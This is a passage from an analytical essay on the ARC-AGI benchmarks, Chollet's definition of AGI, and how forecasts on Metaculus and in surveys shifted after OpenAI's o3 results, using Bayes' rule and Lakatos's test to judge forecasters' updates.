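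Familiarity with the format was an issue here too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model's gain over its predecessor was far smaller on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unusual way.

Before the scores rose, Chollet had said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize kept to this view in September, calling Astra meaningful progress but not AGI. It also acknowledged that it had wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win. On the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

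### No more easy tests

In his December 2024 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI, a criterion that doesn't depend on any one test. ARC Prize adopted this as its definition and says the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI has to shrink to zero. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this gap is a moving target, so making ever harder tests is part of the plan.

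The criterion has an advantage over a fixed test because a company can't train for tasks that nobody has invented yet. It is also why a model could beat ARC-AGI-2 without anyone at ARC Prize announcing AGI.

That standard is demanding, though. Even if AI could do 99% of the short tasks that people find easy, a designer could fill a set of 120 puzzles from the other 1%, and the best model would start near zero. The first scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 show that a gap existed, but not how wide it was. Under the looser definition of AGI, a system that matches people across most cognitive work, AGI could arrive while Chollet is still finding tasks it fails.

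It is also impossible to observe directly that a task cannot be created, because the designers might just have run out of ideas. How long each new test lasts is easier to observe. That time has fallen from five years to eleven months and then, if Astra's higher score counts, to about six months. Three tests from one organisation make a short series, and the third differs too much from the others for a precise comparison. The trend is still some evidence against reading the early ARC-AGI-2 scores as a sign that the gap would last.

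ARC Prize's working rule has been to count a puzzle as "easy for regular humans" if at least two people out of about ten solve it, so a puzzle that most people fail can qualify. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would not qualify if "easy" meant that nearly everyone succeeds. By about the end of 2025, models had matched the average participant on the test as a whole.

ARC Prize's plans are the hardest to reconcile with Chollet's criterion. It says that ARC-AGI-3 has closed, predictable rules and lacks the open-endedness of the real world, and that its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to make further ones. A test of innovation might still be easy for ordinary people, who do invent things in small ways, but hardly anyone can improve an AI system. By Chollet's criterion, failing a test of self-improvement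 would not count against a model, because most people would fail it too.

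## Whether the result moved forecasts, and whether it should have

Few people wrote down a date for AGI before OpenAI announced o3's ARC-AGI-1 score on 20 December 2024, then wrote down another soon after. Without both dates, it is hard to tell whether the score changed someone's forecast or only made them feel more strongly about the one they had.

### The Metaculus medians

The best public record comes from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a system will first meet four conditions, including general robotic ability. Archived copies of the question are undated, but they can be ordered by the number of forecasters, which rises over time.

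| Copy of the question | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1,421 forecasters | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 |
| Metaculus, 1,437 forecasters | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| Metaculus, 1,499 forecasters | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Metaculus, 1,741 forecasters | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |

A December 2024 summary of AGI forecasts says Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, which fits the copy with 1,421 forecasters. The copy with 1,499 seems to date from early 2025, and the last copy from about August 2025. If those dates are right, the median forecast date moved about 20 months earlier around the time of the o3 announcement, but by August it was later than before o3.

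The timing is consistent with o3 having caused the change but doesn't prove it. Other things happened in the same weeks, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By the third copy, 78 more people had joined the question, so newcomers may account for some of the change. Even if o3 caused all of it, the ARC score was only one of several results OpenAI announced that day.

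The late end of the distribution moved further than the early end. Between the first and third copies, the 75% date came forward by four years and the 25% date by eight months. Perhaps the forecasters who thought AGI was distant changed their minds most, but the 25% date was also only two years away and had less room to move. The change was small compared with earlier ones, since in 2020 the median had been about 50 years away.

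Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has easier criteria. Its median moved from 11 December 2026, with 1,554 forecasters, to 14 October 2026, with 1,581. Nothing links this two-month change to a particular event.

### A survey that was open when o3 arrived

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 respondents forecast how AI would do on several measures by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while it was still open. Those who responded after the announcement were generally more bullish.

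The clearest change in forecasts was on FrontierMath, where the best score before o3 was 2%. In the weeks before the announcement, survey respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score OpenAI then reported for o3, which the survey counted as 24% after adjusting for cost. Respondents who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

The survey is good evidence that o3 surprised people, but it is weak evidence about AGI dates and no evidence about ARC specifically, which it did not include. Different people answered before and after the announcement. The organisers also updated the survey's reference scores, so some later respondents saw a FrontierMath score of 24% rather than 2%. That score could lead someone to raise their FrontierMath forecast without changing their mind about AGI.

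Respondents gave a date for "High Level Machine Intelligence", defined as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the published comparisons of answers before and after o3 do not include it. There were also few skeptics to compare. Half of the respondents expected such a system by 2030 and 90% by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

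One forecaster made predictions about a week before the o3 announcement and compared them with the results a year later. They had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, so sharply raising all their forecasts in response to o3 would have made most of them worse.

### What people said about their own views

The forum commenter who had found Chollet's case against language models convincing called the result a huge update. This was the clearest statement that ARC itself had changed someone's mind. Others reacted to the whole announcement. One had hoped for a normal life for at least another decade and wrote that this "just doesn't seem possible anymore". Another had seen reports that scaling was over as a last hope of avoiding mass unemployment.

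Some forum users reported little change. One said their timelines remained in the 2030s. Another found the result very interesting but did not revise their forecast much, and became even less enthusiastic after learning that the model had written 43 million words per puzzle. A third had written ten private problems about two years earlier and had decided to "freak out" when language models solved them. Models could solve one, and that had not changed in a year. This commenter was only slightly more worried after the announcement, doubted that o3 would do better, and promised to test it and post the result.

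These comments are a poor sample, because people whose views had not changed had less reason to write. Hardly anyone gave probabilities from both before and after the announcement. Several of the most alarmed commenters already expected AGI soon. One wrote that they would hate for their fast timelines to turn out to be right, which suggests they had become more confident in their existing date rather than changed it.

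There is also little record of whether o3 changed well-known people's AGI forecasts. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but its scored questions did not include a date for AGI. Her comments on o3 that Mowshowitz collected are mostly about what the model might be able to do. Tamay Besiroglu had recorded a forecast in advance, but it was for FrontierMath. Gary Marcus rejected the claim that o3 was AGI but gave no date for AGI.

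In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin recalls that short timelines "swept the AI world" after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. He says sentiment swung back in the second half of 2025. His account matches the movement on Metaculus and suggests that many people revised their views, in both directions. But it doesn't separate the effect of o3 from that of o1, and it describes the general mood more than the views of either camp. There is too little evidence to say whether committed believers and skeptics moved closer together or further apart.

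### How one score can push two people apart

If the two sides' forecasts had moved apart, that would not necessarily be irrational. Suppose, using invented numbers, that person A sees a 70% chance of AGI arriving within ten years and person B sees a 10% chance.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each person multiplies their odds of short timelines by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if timelines are short divided by its probability if they are long. Their estimate rises if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

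| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of short timelines before o3 | 70% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio for o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance after that score | 87.5% | 11.8% |
| Likelihood ratio for the low scores on ARC-AGI-2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance after both results | 86% | 6% |

A's odds after o3's first score are 7/3 × 3, or 7 to 1, which is 87.5%. B's are 1/9 × 1.2, or about 0.13 to 1, which is 11.8%. Both estimates rise, but A's rises by far more. When o3 does badly on ARC-AGI-2, A regards this as normal for a new test and B regards it as revealing. They started 60 points apart and end 80 apart, although both saw the same results and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

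The likelihood ratios come from auxiliary assumptions. Let *q* be the probability that ARC-AGI-1 is a fair test of handling new problems. Suppose A and B agree that, if the test is fair, a score like o3's by the end of 2024 had a 50% chance if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. They also agree that if the test is not fair, practice and heavy computation could produce the score, so the chance was 50% either way. The likelihood ratio is then

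0.5 / (0.1*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)).

A's ratio is about 3 if A thinks the test is 83% likely to be fair, and B's is about 1.2 if B thinks it is 21% likely. They can therefore get the two ratios in the table while disagreeing only about how likely the test is to be fair.

The score also makes both of them trust the test less. A's confidence that it is fair falls from 83% to 79%, and B's falls from 21% to 7%. Because B thinks short timelines are unlikely, B considered a high score much more probable on an unfair test than on a fair one. Bayes' rule therefore requires B to trust the test less after a model passes it, even though this can look like special pleading. The rule doesn't establish whether 21% was a reasonable starting point.

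Epoch AI points out that people may have long timelines because they consider benchmarks a weak guide to general ability, even if they expect scores to rise quickly. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Forecasters who differ in this way could expect the same future ARC scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

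In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions overall, so their accuracy doesn't show which group is right about AGI. Evidence about practical use may help more. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. This is evidence against discounting benchmarks on the grounds that useful work lags behind them, though revenue is also an imperfect measure of how general a system is.

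People also disagreed about what models could do before o3. One forum commenter argued that even a small ability to generalise would be exciting if AI had previously had none, but thought AI had been able to generalise a little for years. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, could often identify an upside-down picture of a familiar kind of object. By this argument, o3 was an advance but brought AI only slightly closer to AGI.

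Another commenter replied that GPT-3 would not have solved these puzzles even with a trillion attempts, so o3 had improved in some way that mattered. The reply is convincing about o3's ability to generalise, but it doesn't answer the objection about the Moon. Someone can accept that the improvement was real and still think that further improvements of the same kind will never add up to AGI. For that person the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so neither o3's first score nor the low score on ARC-AGI-2 should have changed their forecast much.

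### Lakatos's test

Bayes' rule allows people with different assumptions to respond differently to the same result, so the assumptions need checking. One simple check is whether someone stated the assumption before the result. An assumption made up afterwards may still be true, but it is easier to fit to the result.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a more demanding test. He thought scientists were often right to protect a central theory by changing their auxiliary assumptions, but he judged such changes by whether they also predicted something new and whether the prediction came true. He called a line of research "progressive" if its changes kept leading to successful new predictions and "degenerating" if its defenders only explained each setback after it occurred.

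In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to reconcile an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory in the same way, by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

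Lakatos did not think a single failure was enough reason to abandon a line of research, since the research might recover. His test works best on a record of several predictions, and the record in the argument over o3 covers less than two years.

### Evidence that can count both ways

Under probability theory, a person's estimate before a result is known must also equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. So if one outcome would lower the estimate, the opposite outcome must raise it.

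B was at 11.8% before seeing any ARC-AGI-2 scores. If B gave low scores an 80% chance and high scores a 20% chance, and low scores lower B's forecast to about 6%, then high scores must raise it to about 34%, because 0.8 × 6.25% plus 0.2 × 34% is roughly 11.8%. B can't consistently drop to 6% after a low score but stay at 12% after a high one.

B could object that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because developers can train on similar puzzles. The objection is sensible, but it commits B to a forecast about the test. Suppose a failure halves B's odds of short timelines and a pass multiplies them by only 1.2. If *h* is the chance of a pass when timelines are long, the chance when they are short is 1.2*h*. For a failure to halve the odds, 1 − 1.2*h* must equal 0.5(1 − *h*), so *h* is about 71%. Averaging over short and long timelines, B must have thought a pass about 73% likely. Someone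 who confidently predicted that language models would fail the new test therefore cannot also say that a pass would have been weak evidence.

The same rule applies to A. If A also gave low scores an 80% chance, and would have lowered their estimate only from 87.5% to 86% after seeing them, then high scores can raise it only to about 92%. A believer who dismisses poor early results as normal should therefore become only slightly more confident when later results are good.

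With these numbers, high scores on ARC-AGI-2 would leave A at 92% and B at 34%. That 58-point gap would be much smaller than the 80-point gap after the low scores, but about the same as the gap before o3. Treating evidence evenly keeps A and B from moving further apart, but it doesn't bring them to agreement.

Some forecasters have revised their forecasts in response to disappointing evidence. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the researcher counts its absence as a reason for longer timelines, and thinks full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a large breakthrough that broke with existing trends. The researcher dated models by public release, which placed o3 in 2025, and progress that year still did not look unusually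 fast.

### Three assumptions from the o3 debate

The claim that prices would fall does well on all three checks. Chollet and others made it on the day of the announcement, when they knew the test had been expensive but no one knew what later prices would be. It was a new prediction, and within a year other models had reached similar scores for far less money. At least one person who held this view, the LessWrong commenter who promised a "massive update" if costs stayed high, also said in advance what would count against it.

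The fall in price should also move people who objected to the cost. Anyone who relied on Ord's estimate of five years now has to give that objection to short timelines much less weight. But cheaper answers to the puzzles are no more relevant to AGI than expensive ones, so the case for short timelines still needs other evidence.

The objection that training explains the score has a more mixed record. Chollet had raised the general possibility in June 2024, but the specific complaint about training on 300 public puzzles came only after the result, when OpenAI disclosed it. The retest of the released o3 probably rules out the claim that training accounts for the whole rise from o1, but training could still explain part of the score. The released model scored lower than the preview but higher than o1, and a skeptic who cites the first comparison has to count the second as well.

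Skeptics later extended the assumption of unseen training on ARC material to the high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The assumption implied that models might show traces of that material, and ARC Prize found some in Gemini's reasoning. Because it made this successful new prediction, the extension was not a degenerating move that only explained away each pass. To keep the assumption testable, skeptics would have to say how well a model without such training must score before they would accept the result as evidence of reasoning.

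The assumption that "the next test will expose it" was right at first, and it remains true of o3. Chollet's prediction that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2 was one of the clearest and most successful forecasts in this debate.

Some skeptics also took the low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that AGI was far away. Other models passed 90% within a year and a half, so anyone who lowered their estimate in 2025 has to raise it again. They may keep part of the reduction, because the first models did fail and later ones may have trained more on similar tasks. But lowering the estimate again for the low opening scores on ARC-AGI-3, without first counting the passes on ARC-AGI-2, would break the rule. If B halved the odds after each new test's low opening scores and ignored every later pass, three tests would take B from 11.8% to under 2%, even if models went on to beat all three.

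Believers can make the same mistake in the other direction. They explained the low scores by saying that models normally do badly on new tests at first. That explanation predicted a rapid rise, which happened on ARC-AGI-2 and again on ARC-AGI-3, so it passes Lakatos's test. But a believer who tripled the odds each time models passed a test, and ignored the low scores that came first, would go from 70% confidence to over 98% after three tests. To meet the last check, believers needed to say how long a period of low scores would make them lengthen their timelines.

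The forum commenter with ten private problems nearly met all three checks. The problems existed two years before o3, the commenter had decided in advance what would cause alarm, and the promise to report back applied whether or not the model succeeded. But nobody else could see the problems or judge whether solving them would mean anything for AGI.
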